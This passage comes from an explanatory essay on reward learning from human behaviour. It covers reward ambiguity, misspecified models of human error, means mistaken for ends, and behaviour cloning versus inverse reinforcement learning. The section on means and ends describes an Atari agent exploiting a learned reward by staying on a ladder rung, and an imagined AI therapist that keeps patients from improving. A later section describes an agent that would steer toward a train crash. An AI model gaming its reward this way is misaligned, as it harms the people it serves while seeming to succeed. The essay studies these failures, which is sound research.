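The second row excludes the zero reward in most cases. If everything were worth 0, driving would be as good as the bus, and the nurse would sometimes drive. But the café could still be worth 2 or 2 million. Knowing the optimal behaviour also never guarantees that we can rank the policies that aren't best, except in environments with one state and two actions. Pitis raised this worry about agents with limited abilities.

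Redistribution, in the third row, applies when an action's outcome is partly random and the reward depends on that outcome. Skalse and Abate imagine an agent on a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it is equally likely to land directly to the right or on either of the squares diagonally to the right, and the other directions work in the same way. Suppose one reward gives 3 for landing directly to the right, −3 for landing directly to the left, and 0 otherwise. Another gives −3 directly to the right and 3 on each right-hand diagonal, with the signs reversed on the left. Under both rewards, trying to go right is worth 1 on average, trying to go left is worth −1, and trying to go up or down is worth 0, so no behaviour on the slippery grid can distinguish them. If every move went straight, an agent with the first reward would go right and an agent with the second would go left.

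Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Wherever an action's results have changed, even slightly, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can give that action any average value. They point out that the theorem depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, redistribution is impossible, though the nurse's problem remains.

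These theorems describe the worst case. They prove that a bad reward fits the data, but not that an algorithm would choose it. On the slippery grid, a learner that prefers simple rewards would probably pick the first one. Skalse and Abate accept that such a preference can help if the true reward is likely to be simple too. The preference would not help in the nurse example, because liking coffee and liking buses are equally simple.

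### Why mistakes are informative

A nurse who always takes the bus reveals only that it is better than driving. But under Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, a nurse with the rewards above takes the bus 69% of the time. The natural logarithm of the odds, 69 to 31, is 0.8, which is exactly the difference in reward between the bus and driving. Skalse and colleagues make the same point about people who compare two recorded attempts at a task. Someone who never makes a mistake reveals only which attempt is better, while the rate of mistakes shows how much better it is.

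Noisy demonstrators also visit more states. Given enough time, they take every action in every state they can reach. When a perfect demonstrator avoids a state, the reward there can be anything too low to make going there worthwhile.

All this assumes that we know the form of the demonstrator's noise. If we don't know β, we can't tell large rewards and an error-prone demonstrator from small rewards and a more reliable one. We then can't recover the scale of the reward, but we can still rank policies. Other errors in the behavioural model are more serious.

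### The economists' version

Economists reached similar conclusions earlier. Rawat and Rust credit several works, including one by Rust from 1994 and a 2002 paper by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, with showing that choices alone don't determine rewards. With S states and A actions, the reward has S × A unknown values. But the probabilities of the actions in each state must add up to 1, so a policy supplies only S × (A − 1) independent numbers. This leaves one number per state undetermined, which is exactly how many a potential function has.

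Economists usually address this by assuming that they already know the reward for one action in every state, called the anchor action. Lee and colleagues did this when they assumed that readers get a reward of 0 for stopping. In the nurse's case, suppose we know that driving is worth 1 and the café stop is worth 2. The bus trip is worth 0.8 more than driving, or 1.8 in total, and the café stop accounts for 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 of that, so the ride itself must be worth 0. But if we wrongly assume that the café stop is worth 0, the same calculation makes the ride worth 1.8. Both versions fit the nurse's behaviour perfectly, so we can't tell from the fit that the anchor is wrong.

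Rawat and Rust give an extreme example: set the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. For the nurse, this gives about −0.37 for the bus, −1.17 for driving and 0 for the café stop, where there is no choice. This reward always fits the data perfectly. But it is a cloned policy written as a reward, so a learner using it would still prefer the bus after the café stop had gone.

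### Watching in more than one environment

We can also use the change of route that exposed the problem to solve it. Suppose we keep watching the nurse after the bus starts skipping the café, and they now drive 73% of the time. From those odds, we can infer that driving is worth 1 more than the bus ride alone. Before the change, the bus ride and the café together were worth 0.8 more than driving, so the café contributes 1.8. Since the café comes one step later, the stop itself is worth 1.8/0.9 = 2. We still can't tell whether the same amount has been added to the rewards for both ways of leaving home, but that never affects the choice.

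In 2016, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh proposed using several environments. Rawat and Rust report that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that two environments are enough to determine the reward up to a constant, if their transition probabilities differ enough. The proof assumes maximum causal entropy and a reward that doesn't depend on the next state. The differences also have to be of the right kind. If the second town had a new car park but the same bus route, we would learn nothing more about coffee.

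Different discount factors can serve the same purpose. Suppose a second nurse has the same tastes but a discount factor of 0.5, and takes the bus half the time. For this nurse, the bus trip is worth exactly as much as driving, while for the first it was worth 0.8 more. This is only because the café counts for 0.5 instead of 0.9, so 0.4c = 0.8 and c is again 2. Rawat and Rust report that Yao and colleagues showed in 2024 that watching experts with different planning horizons can identify both the reward and the discount factors.

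The layout of a single environment can affect whether demonstrations single out one reward. Kuno Kim and colleagues showed in 2021 that, in maximum entropy models, the reward can be identified only if the map of possible moves has certain properties. One is that the numbers of steps the agent can take to return to a state have no common divisor greater than one.

Every method that combines data assumes that the reward stays the same. If the nurse takes the bus to meet a friend at the café and the friend later moves away, the mornings before and after the move have different rewards. Combining them would produce a wrong answer with high confidence. If people's preferences depend on their role, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think, this problem would arise regularly.

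Noisy comparisons between short clips may be easier to collect than data from a second environment, and Skalse and colleagues prove that they can determine the reward for every possible step exactly. For example, asking the nurse to choose between a bus ride with no café at the end and a drive would separate the two explanations. Comparing whole journeys from home would not, because both rewards give each journey the same total. The theorem requires some odd questions, such as whether a single step is better than nothing.

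### Choosing from the feasible set

If no further data are available, a learner can keep the whole feasible set instead of picking one reward from it. But Lazzati and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn this set efficiently when the number of states is large, even if the rewards and transitions are weighted sums of known features. They therefore measure how compatible each reward is with the demonstrations, instead of only testing whether it is feasible. Their measure is the gap between the best possible return under that reward and the demonstrator's return, and a smaller gap means a better fit. In the same setting, the amount of data needed to estimate this gap depends on the number of features, not the number of states. This solves the problem of scale but doesn't reduce the ambiguity, since a reward of 0 for everything has a gap of 0.

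The learner still has to act. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, complain that most methods pick an arbitrary reward from the set, act as if it were the true one and give no estimate of the possible damage. They propose choosing the action whose worst result across the set is least bad:

choose x to minimise the largest loss L(r, x) over all feasible rewards r.

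Suppose the bus now skips the café and we have narrowed the nurse's reward down to the two in the table. Taking the bus loses 1 if the nurse likes coffee, and driving loses 0.8 if the nurse likes buses. The policy with the smallest worst-case loss takes the bus 44% of the time and loses about 0.44 on average under either reward. Lazzati and Metelli use this smallest worst-case loss to measure how uninformative the data are for a particular purpose. For the old bus route it would be 0, because the same trip is best under both rewards. By contrast, a Bayesian learner that found the two rewards equally likely would always drive, since driving is worth 1 on average and the bus is worth 0.9.

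When the output has to be a reward instead of a policy, the same rule picks a kind of centre of the feasible set, the reward whose greatest distance from any member is smallest. This centre can lie outside the set, as the centre of a ring lies outside the ring, so the safest reward to report may be one that we know to be false.

Planning for the worst case makes sense if a mistake would be very harmful. It can also be too cautious, because a far-fetched reward counts as much as a plausible one. Anyone with good reason to think that nurses prefer coffee to buses should take that into account.

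### Several imperfect demonstrators

Demonstrators who don't perform optimally can still narrow the feasible set if we know roughly how good they are. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) give each demonstrator a bound ε on how far their behaviour could fall short of optimal. The learner keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their own bound. Each new demonstrator adds a condition, so the set can only shrink or stay the same.

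Kim and colleagues require the rewards for all combinations of state and action to be non-negative and add up to 1, which gives the bounds a fixed unit. They show when a new demonstrator is certain to shrink the set of possible rewards. Suppose the earlier demonstrators used 100 combinations between them. A reward of 0.01 for each of these and 0 for the rest makes all of them optimal. Under this reward, a new demonstrator who spends 20% of the time on unused combinations would earn 20% less, a loss of 0.002 per step. If we know that the new demonstrator is less than 0.002 per step below the best, we can rule this reward out.

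Two further theorems limit how bad the true expert could look under any reward left in the set. One applies when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves much like the expert. The other applies when, for every badly wrong reward, there is a demonstrator who is already near their bound and whom that reward would push past it, even if no demonstrator is close to the expert.

These results still leave the reward ambiguous. A constant reward passes the test because it makes the true expert optimal, but it makes every other policy optimal too, so it can't be used to distinguish good behaviour from bad. Kim and colleagues therefore choose, from the rewards that pass, the one that most favours the demonstrators over a policy known to be poor, such as acting at random.

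They tested the method on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 shortcut portals. In one experiment, each demonstrator knew about a single portal and ignored the rest. The researchers measured how far the true expert fell short of the best possible score under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. Under a maximum entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method fits the pooled behaviour and 19 of the 20 demonstrators ignore any given portal. When each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so that the twentieth was an expert, the shortfall dropped to 0.002 under the new method and 0.330 under the maximum entropy method.

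A second test used a small language model and arithmetic problems that require up to five tools. Each of five demonstrators could use only one tool properly. The learned scores ranked a perfect answer above one with at most one mistake 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the maximum entropy method. The maximum entropy method therefore did worse than a constant reward, which would have scored 50%.

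Both tests favoured the new method because the demonstrators' skills were complementary by design. The theorems also require correct bounds, and overstating a demonstrator's skill may lead the learner to reject the true reward. Kim and colleagues admit that the bounds are often unknown in practice. They suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while checking the results on separate data.

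### When the ambiguity matters

Most of this ambiguity is harmless if the learner will use the reward in the same environment where it watched the person. If the person fits one of the two noisy models, the learned reward ranks every policy correctly in that environment. For example, the nurse's robot chauffeur can rank policies correctly there without determining whether the nurse is drawn by the coffee or the bus.

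After some changes, the two rewards still make the same predictions. Suppose the bus company introduces a fare that lowers the nurse's reward by 1. The bus trip is now worth 0.8 under both rewards, and both predict that the nurse will take it 45% of the time. The shaping terms still cancel because the fare changes the reward by a known amount and does not change the transitions. Rawat and Rust cite Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021), who find that important classes of predictions do not depend on the assumptions used to single out a reward, though others depend heavily on them.

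Changes to what actions lead to are the dangerous ones, and Ng and Russell had these changes in mind when they called rewards transferable. Demonstrations from one environment, however many there are, don't by themselves guarantee that a learned reward will transfer across such changes. That guarantee also requires a second environment, a trustworthy anchor or a justified restriction on the reward, such as the one Fu and colleagues used.

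The ambiguity matters to a biologist who wants to know what a bee is seeking, even if nothing in the environment changes. Two rewards can predict every flight equally well and still explain the flights differently.

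## Can a learner separate what people want from their mistakes and their means?

So far we have assumed that the learner knows exactly how a person turns a reward into actions, but no real learner does. People misjudge risks, overlook options and give in to temptation, and psychologists are still discovering new ways they err. A learner that doesn't know how someone errs has to infer both what the person wants and how well they pursue it from a single record of what they did.

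### The same behaviour from opposite rewards

A chess beginner leaves the queen where the opponent can take it. Most people would say the beginner wants to win and missed the threat, but a skilled player who wanted to lose might make the same move. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this problem arises with any behaviour. They use "planner" to mean whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour, including the person's biases. If the planner is p and the reward is R, the behaviour is p(R). Even a learner that knows what the person would do in every possible situation can only look for pairs of p and R that produce that behaviour.

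| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| R: winning is good | p: tries to get what it wants, with a beginner's blind spots |
| −R: winning is bad | −p: treats any reward as p would treat its opposite |
| 0 for everything | makes these moves whatever the reward is |
| 1 for each move the beginner actually makes, 0 for any other | takes the highest immediate reward |

Every row predicts the same moves. In the second row, the two minus signs cancel. The planner in the third row ignores the reward, so the pair would still fit if we replaced the 0 with any other reward. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine has no safe way to act on such evidence, because whatever it does, there is some reward it can't rule out under which its loss is at least half the largest possible.

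A second environment helped with the nurse who took the bus, but it doesn't help here because the learner already knows what the beginner would do in every situation, and all four rows imply the same behavior.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not identify the right pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Running the planner on the reward reproduces the behaviour and takes only one short instruction, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The pairs in the last two rows of the table add little more than a line or two of code to the behaviour, so they are about as simple as an explanation can get. The pairs in the first two rows differ only by the minus signs, so they are about equally complex.

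They also argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than the last two rows, because it has to specify which actions were mistakes and how serious each one was, and the behaviour doesn't contain that information. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner would have to specify the size of each such effect. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and the same person may answer differently when the questions come in a different order. The claim that the sensible explanation is more complex is a conjecture. The results also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the right answer is a single symbol. But the tie between R and −R doesn't depend on the conjecture, and a learner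 that confuses the two would do the opposite of what the person wants.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued that modelling human error is the hard part of learning what people want. A perfect model of a person's behaviour also reproduces their mistakes. To do better than the person, a machine has to know which actions were mistakes, and it can't learn this just by predicting the actions more accurately.

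People nevertheless judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone, about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They call these normative assumptions. Some are easy to add. Assuming that chess players usually try to win removes the second row of the table, and assuming that people who groan after a move regret it would help to identify mistakes in thousands of games. The theorem is therefore a serious objection to learning values from behaviour with no other assumptions, which hardly anyone proposes to do.

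Observing how a person reaches a decision can help too. In their example, Alice holds a full house at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and call because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and call because his confident play has convinced her that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites. If we could see that her decision depended on the cards and not on Bob's manner, we would know that she wanted the money. For a person, this would require knowing which brain activity represents the cards.

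### How far small errors spread

The assumption that people mostly try to get what they want rules out the perverse explanations, but it doesn't settle details such as how far ahead someone plans. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how wrong each standard behavioural model can be before the learned reward is wrong too. Their results assume unlimited data.

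| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policy right | Errors that leave the ranking of all policies right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | none | the ranking isn't guaranteed even without errors |
| Boltzmann rationality | any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | a wrong noise level β |
| Maximum causal entropy | a wrong noise level, and others that are hard to describe | a wrong noise level |

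The middle row shows that a learner can be quite wrong about the pattern of someone's mistakes and still find the best policy, as long as the person gets each decision right more often than they make any particular mistake. But the learner could find the same policy without learning a reward, by copying the person's most common action in each state. The condition also fails for systematic mistakes, such as those of a smoker who wants to quit but lights up every time.

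None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong assumption about what the person expects each action to lead to. A follow-up paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), measures the resulting error on a scale from 0, where two rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite ways. Two unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. If the learner is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about what actions lead to, the error can't be guaranteed to stay below 0.5. This matters in practice because published estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely.

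The size of the resulting error depends on what else the learner knows. Suppose the nurse's discount factor is 0.91, making the bus trip worth 0.91 × 2 = 1.82, but the learner assumes 0.9. If it knows the rewards for driving and for the bus ride, it calculates that the café is worth 1.82/0.9, or about 2.02, which is close to the true value of 2. If it knows only the reward for driving, it could infer a huge reward for the ride and a huge penalty for the café. In the last section, that combination made driving the better choice once the discount factor changed.

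A small error in the assumed discount factor does little harm when the learner has few unknowns, but can do unlimited harm when the reward can take any form. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that they analyze the worst case and that restricting the possible rewards could remove the bad cases. For example, if only one step in the task carries a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best. However, it is difficult to restrict the rewards without excluding the true one.

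Skalse and Abate also considered small errors in the observed behaviour itself, which any finite sample will contain. Someone who chooses tea 51% of the time might choose it 49% of the time in the sample, and the learner would then get the preference backwards. They prove that no behavioural model in which behaviour varies smoothly with the reward can exclude such reversals. Requiring the reward to have a minimum size doesn't help, because the learner can reach the minimum by adding shaping terms, which don't affect behaviour, while the part that does affect behaviour stays tiny.

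This result is less alarming than it sounds because its scale counts a reversed ranking as the greatest possible error even if the person hardly cares. Someone who is nearly indifferent between tea and coffee loses very little by getting the wrong one. But a near-even split can also mean that the choice was hard. Patients choosing between two unfamiliar drugs might split 51 to 49 even when one would be far better for them.

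### When better models give better rewards

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, though they began with a bad case of their own. For any task with continuous actions, they could construct an imaginary person who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes but whose reward is very far from the one it infers. In their example, the person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the learner sees one such choice. If the person's reward has one extreme form, they are a billion times more likely than the learner's model predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval around the observed one. The interval can be so narrow that the model is still almost perfect on average. But the single observation is then overwhelming evidence for the extreme reward, which the learner's model doesn't account for.

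No real person is likely to be biased towards exactly the actions in the data. Hong and colleagues therefore looked for a condition that excludes such cases, and settled on strong log-concavity. It roughly means that as some reward rises, an action that has started to become less popular can't become popular again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under this condition,

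average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model.

The divergence measures how badly the model predicts the person's actions in the situations the person encounters. The constant c is larger when behaviour depends more strongly on the reward. If the bound holds, work on better models of people is worthwhile, because the largest possible error in the reward shrinks in proportion to the error in the model.

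Hong and colleagues also derived limits on the divergence for particular biases. For a wrong discount factor, the limit is

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (error in the discount factor) / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)),

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the assumed and true discount factors. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and factors of 0.9 and 0.89, this comes to about 9. A model that simply guessed among the five actions at random would have a divergence of at most 1.6. The formula shows that the error shrinks with the bias, but it is too loose to certify a real system.

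They tested the idea in three small grids, where an agent could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or risk a longer route past lava to a better goal. A simulated demonstrator who underestimated the risk of slipping headed for the goal too often, and a short-sighted one stopped at the waypoint too often. In both cases, the error in the learned reward grew steadily with the divergence. The same was true in *Lunar Lander*, a video game about landing a spacecraft, where the learner had to infer the location of the landing pad.

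Ten people also played *Lunar Lander*. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed they were flying well would tend to infer the wrong location for the landing pad. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the ten players and treated it as the true human policy. They then gave the learner a series of models of the players, ranging from a near-optimal pilot to the imitation. The learner's error in inferring the reward shrank as the model got closer to the imitation.

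This is some of the best evidence from real behaviour, but the test was easy. The learner had only one number to infer, so the trade-offs that misled it about the nurse could not arise. The researchers also produced the better models by mixing in the right answer. The experiment shows that a good enough model of people would help, but it doesn't show that anybody can build one. Skalse and Abate add that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, which rarely exists, and measure error by the distance between the rewards' parameters. Doubling every reward increases that distance without changing any decision.

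### Options that the person never considered

A learner can also be wrong about what the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys peanuts in expensive, flashy packaging without noticing that the shop also sells a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

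Freedman and colleagues simulated this kind of error in four 20-by-20 grids containing lava and a goal. A simulated person picked the best path from one list, and the robot interpreted the choice as if it had come from another. The table shows the average reward the robot lost over 24 trials, compared with a robot that knew the right list. Negative numbers mean the error helped.

| Who has the best path on their list | How the lists differ | Average loss |
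|---|---|---|
| both | the robot's leaves out some of the person's paths | 0.04 |
| both | the robot's has extra paths | −0.04 |
| both | each has paths that the other lacks | −0.001 |
| only the robot | the robot's has extra paths | 0.228 |
| only the robot | each has paths that the other lacks | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so the typical error did no harm. The figures of 0.04 and −0.04 are equal and opposite because swapping the two lists turns one kind of error into the other. If the person would make the same choice from either list, each case where an error does harm is matched by one where the opposite error helps by the same amount.

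The worst single loss in the last row was 24.7. In that case, the person might have had only two paths to choose from, both through lava, and picked the one with slightly less. If the robot's list also includes several shorter and safer paths, the person seems to have chosen the worst one available, and the robot infers that they like lava and long paths.

A realistic bias produced a similar result. Freedman and colleagues imagined a person who takes the word "goal" literally and considers only paths that end at the goal, although a path that stayed away from it would have avoided the lava. The robot lost 0.666 because it assumed the person had considered that path and rejected it.

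They suggest giving the robot a long list of options, because this makes the disastrous case in the last row less likely. That advice would not have helped with the peanuts, where the robot went wrong because its list was too long. The robot needs to find out what the shopper noticed, and asking may be the simplest way.

### Biases that reveal more than rationality does

Biases can also make it easier to infer what people want. A walker at a fork has time either to visit a café now or to reach a summit one step later. The summit is worth 10 and the café 4, but the learner thinks the café is equally likely to be worth 1, 4 or 12.

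A rational walker with a discount factor of 0.9 values the summit at 9 and goes there, from which the learner can infer only that the café isn't worth 12. A short-sighted walker with a discount factor of 0.3 values the summit at 3, so they stop at the café if it is worth 4 or 12, but not if it is worth 1. The learner can therefore distinguish 1 from 4 only by watching the short-sighted walker.

If the learner mistakes the short-sighted walker for a rational one, it becomes certain that the café is worth 12. It assigned the true value a probability of one third before it saw anything, and now assigns it zero.

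*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found both effects in simulations. The researchers made each biased agent by changing one part of the standard calculation of values. Some agents chose noisily. Others were optimistic about chance events, thought they had more control than they did, felt losses more than gains, cared only about the best moment of an experience, or discounted the future too heavily. The agents acted in 20 random environments, each with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 possible rewards. The learner watched up to 30 steps and calculated its updated probabilities exactly.

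When the learner knew the agent's bias, every type of bias except the one based on gains and losses had at least one strength at which the agent's behaviour was more informative than a perfectly rational agent's. A fairly strong optimism was the most informative. Many strengths made inference worse, and Chan and colleagues compared the best setting of each type with rationality, so the result doesn't show that biases help in general. Chan and colleagues also report that treating a biased agent as noisily rational could be worse than ignoring its behaviour and keeping the prior. But a learner that assumed the right type of bias and the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

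Researchers have tried to find the right type in two ways. Some have written biases into their models by hand. Skalse and Abate mention work by Owain Evans and colleagues on people who discount hyperbolically, and so switch to a smaller reward when it gets close, and work by Sumeet Singh and colleagues on attitudes to risk. Others have tried to learn the biases from data. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues used demonstrations from many similar tasks to learn a planner as well as the rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann, who saw an early version, called it a promising first try. That version started with a noisily rational planner, then adjusted it to fit a systematically irrational agent. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah's team concluded that learning biases without prior knowledge is difficult. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect this difficulty, because the noisily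 rational starting point is itself a normative assumption.

### Means mistaken for ends

A learner can misread even a person who makes no mistakes. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, in which case an assistant should cook them more often. Or she may dislike them and eat them as a means to health, in which case the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that confusing means with ends can be disastrous.

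Their example has three states. In the ordinary state, the reward is 0 and the agent's attempts to leave succeed once in 100 steps on average. Leaving takes it to an intermediate state with a reward of −1, such as an unpleasant chore. From there, it can go on to a goal state with a reward of 20, after which it returns to the ordinary state. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and yields a total reward of 19, or about 0.19 per step. The agent can also stay in the intermediate state for as long as it likes.

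Now suppose that the learned reward is right except that it assigns 1 to the intermediate step, because people seemed keen to get there. Under that reward, the full cycle gives 21 every 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while staying at the intermediate step gives 1 per step, so the agent stays there. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst result possible.

The error arises because people's choices reflect what they expect to happen next. Marklund and colleagues consider a common way to learn rewards, in which people compare two short sequences of behaviour. In their model, a person judges a sequence by the rewards in it plus the value of the state where it ends, but the learner assumes the person counts only the rewards in the sequence. If each sequence is a single move and the data are unlimited, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. In the example, the intermediate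 step would then appear worth 18.6 more than waiting, and the goal 19.8 more.

With longer sequences, the learned reward is a blend of the true reward and the value. In this example, an agent that maximises the blend still completes the cycle when value makes up 6% of it, but stays at the intermediate step for ever when value makes up 7%.

The example requires a goal that is hard to revisit and an easily revisited state that is valuable only because it leads to the goal. Marklund and colleagues find both in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player climbs a ladder to reach a key. When Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent there on a learned reward in 2018, it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. Human therapists ask patients to delay washing for a minute, then for longer.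 An AI that had learned to value the one-minute successes might never ask for longer delays, since a cured patient would stop providing those successes.

Their theorems cover choices between short sequences, not full demonstrations. An IRL algorithm has some protection against mistaking means for ends, because it assumes that people plan ahead and can explain a climb up the ladder by the key at the top. It loses that protection if it underestimates how far ahead people plan. If it assumes a discount factor of 0, it must explain each action by that action's immediate reward, as in the last row of the chess table. Rewarding progress is also harmless if the agent loses the reward when it leaves the state that earned it, as in potential shaping. The agent on the ladder kept collecting its reward because there was no penalty for staying still.

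### Measurements that would show whether human data are safe

Nobody has established whether ordinary human behaviour falls within the range where these errors stay small. Researchers can't check a learned reward against the one in a person's head, as Chan and colleagues point out. But they can pay people to pursue a reward chosen by the researchers, as Hong and colleagues in effect did by telling players where to land. In a harder version of that experiment, the reward would have many unknown weights, and researchers would fit models of human error to one group of players and test them on another. They would then change the environment, train an agent on the reward learned with each model, and measure how much of the true reward it lost. The data would be in the range where errors stay small if the loss fell steadily as the models predicted people better, but not if two models predicted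 people equally well and led to very different losses.

Researchers could also use separate questions to measure people's discount factors and their beliefs about what their actions lead to, then repeat the inference with every value consistent with the answers. An agent could rely on a policy that came out best every time. If the best policy changed from one value to another, better demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't show which policy to use. To find out which options people considered, researchers could track their eye movements in a task like the peanut purchase and see how much removing the options nobody looked at changed the inferred reward.

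Researchers could separate means from ends by adapting a test psychologists use for habits in rats. They could remove the key from the top of the ladder, tell the players, and see whether they still climb. A player who stops was climbing for the key. If the learned reward was still high for reaching the top rung, the learner would have mistaken a means for an end.

Good average results on such tests would not be enough for a machine that pursues its reward very hard. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) describe a railway junction with four possible switch settings. An agent values three of the settings as people do, but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains crash. Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no state of the world as perfect, and a test allows the agent to disagree with them about even one state,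 some set of values that passes the test would lead a powerful enough agent to the worst outcome. They don't show that training is likely to produce such values, and their model isn't specifically about demonstrations. But demonstrators avoid crashes, so they provide the least data where this kind of error would do the most harm. The tests would therefore have to include situations that no competent demonstrator enters. Designers could also limit how hard the machine optimises, for instance by having it choose at random from the best few per cent of its options.

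## Does learning a reward work better than copying the behaviour?

A designer who only needs a machine to do a task could avoid the ambiguities of learning a reward by cloning the demonstrator's behaviour instead. But cloning can fail in other ways, and researchers disagree about how serious those failures are.

### How mistakes add up

Behaviour cloning treats each recorded step as a separate prediction. But when the cloned policy acts, its mistakes affect which situations it meets next. If a cloned driver drifts towards the kerb, it sees a view that never appeared in the demonstrations, because the expert never drifted. It is then more likely to make another mistake. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the task.

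Suppose a cloned driver makes a mistake on 0.1% of steps, and a single mistake takes it off the road permanently. On average, it spends 4.9 steps off the road on a 100-step trip and 18.8 on a 200-step trip, nearly four times as many. The general limit is T²ε mistakes, where T is the number of steps and ε is the error rate on the expert's own route, so the limit for the shorter trip is 10.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The learner drives, the expert labels each situation the learner reaches with the right action, and the learner retrains on all the data so far. If a mistake adds at most u to the total loss when the expert takes over afterwards, the learner's extra loss is at most uTε, with ε now measured in the situations the learner itself reaches. With u = 3,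 the limit for the 100-step trip falls from 10 to 0.3. However, an expert has to stay available throughout training.

For over a decade, this was the standard case against plain cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that much of the problem came from how researchers had measured the prediction error. They analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model heavily for giving a low probability to what the expert did. Practitioners already used this loss widely. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

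expert's return − clone's return ≤ 8R log(2N/δ) / n,

where R is the largest possible total reward, N is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and n is the number of demonstrations. With a million policies, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, about 1,400 demonstrations bring the loss below 0.1. The number of steps doesn't appear in the formula.

This is because longer demonstrations contain more evidence. A policy that errs on 0.1% of steps would disagree with the expert about once in every thousand-step demonstration, so a learner can soon rule it out. Foster and colleagues therefore bound the chance that the clone departs from the expert anywhere in a run, and a run with a departure loses at most R in reward. If every step can earn a reward of 1, R grows in proportion to the length of the task, so the loss grows with the length rather than with its square.

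The result requires the learner to use one rule, or rules with shared parameters, throughout the task, and assumes that the expert's policy is among those the learner can choose from. If the expert sometimes chooses at random, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task's length. But Foster and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, even letting the learner question the expert during training can't improve the general guarantee. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the clone's loss didn't grow with the length of the task.

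Robots usually choose from a continuous range of actions, such as the force on a joint, and for these the theory is much less favourable to copying. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that a clone's errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps. An error that grows by 10% per step is about 14,000 times larger after 100 steps. Errors can grow exponentially even when the system would settle down if left alone.

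Their proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's corrections would destabilise the other's system, but the demonstrations don't contain enough information to tell the systems apart. Doing nothing would be safe in both but wouldn't imitate either expert. A learner that copies smoothly will therefore destabilise one of the systems. The theorem shows that such systems exist, but the walking robot that Foster and colleagues tested evidently isn't one. Still, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) also concludes that the more optimistic theory is a poor fit for continuous control.

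Simchowitz and colleagues found that two popular techniques helped in simulation: diffusion policies, which draw actions from a flexible probability distribution, and action chunking, which commits the robot to several actions at a time. Demonstrations that cover a wider range of situations also help.

Their theorem also covers IRL if the learner has only the demonstrations. Usually, though, the learner also knows how the environment works or can practise in it. This protects IRL from compounding errors because the learner can see where its own mistakes lead and use the reward to judge those situations without calling the expert back. A comparison between IRL with practice and cloning without it therefore can't separate the effect of learning a reward from the effect of practice.

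### Copying the wrong cue

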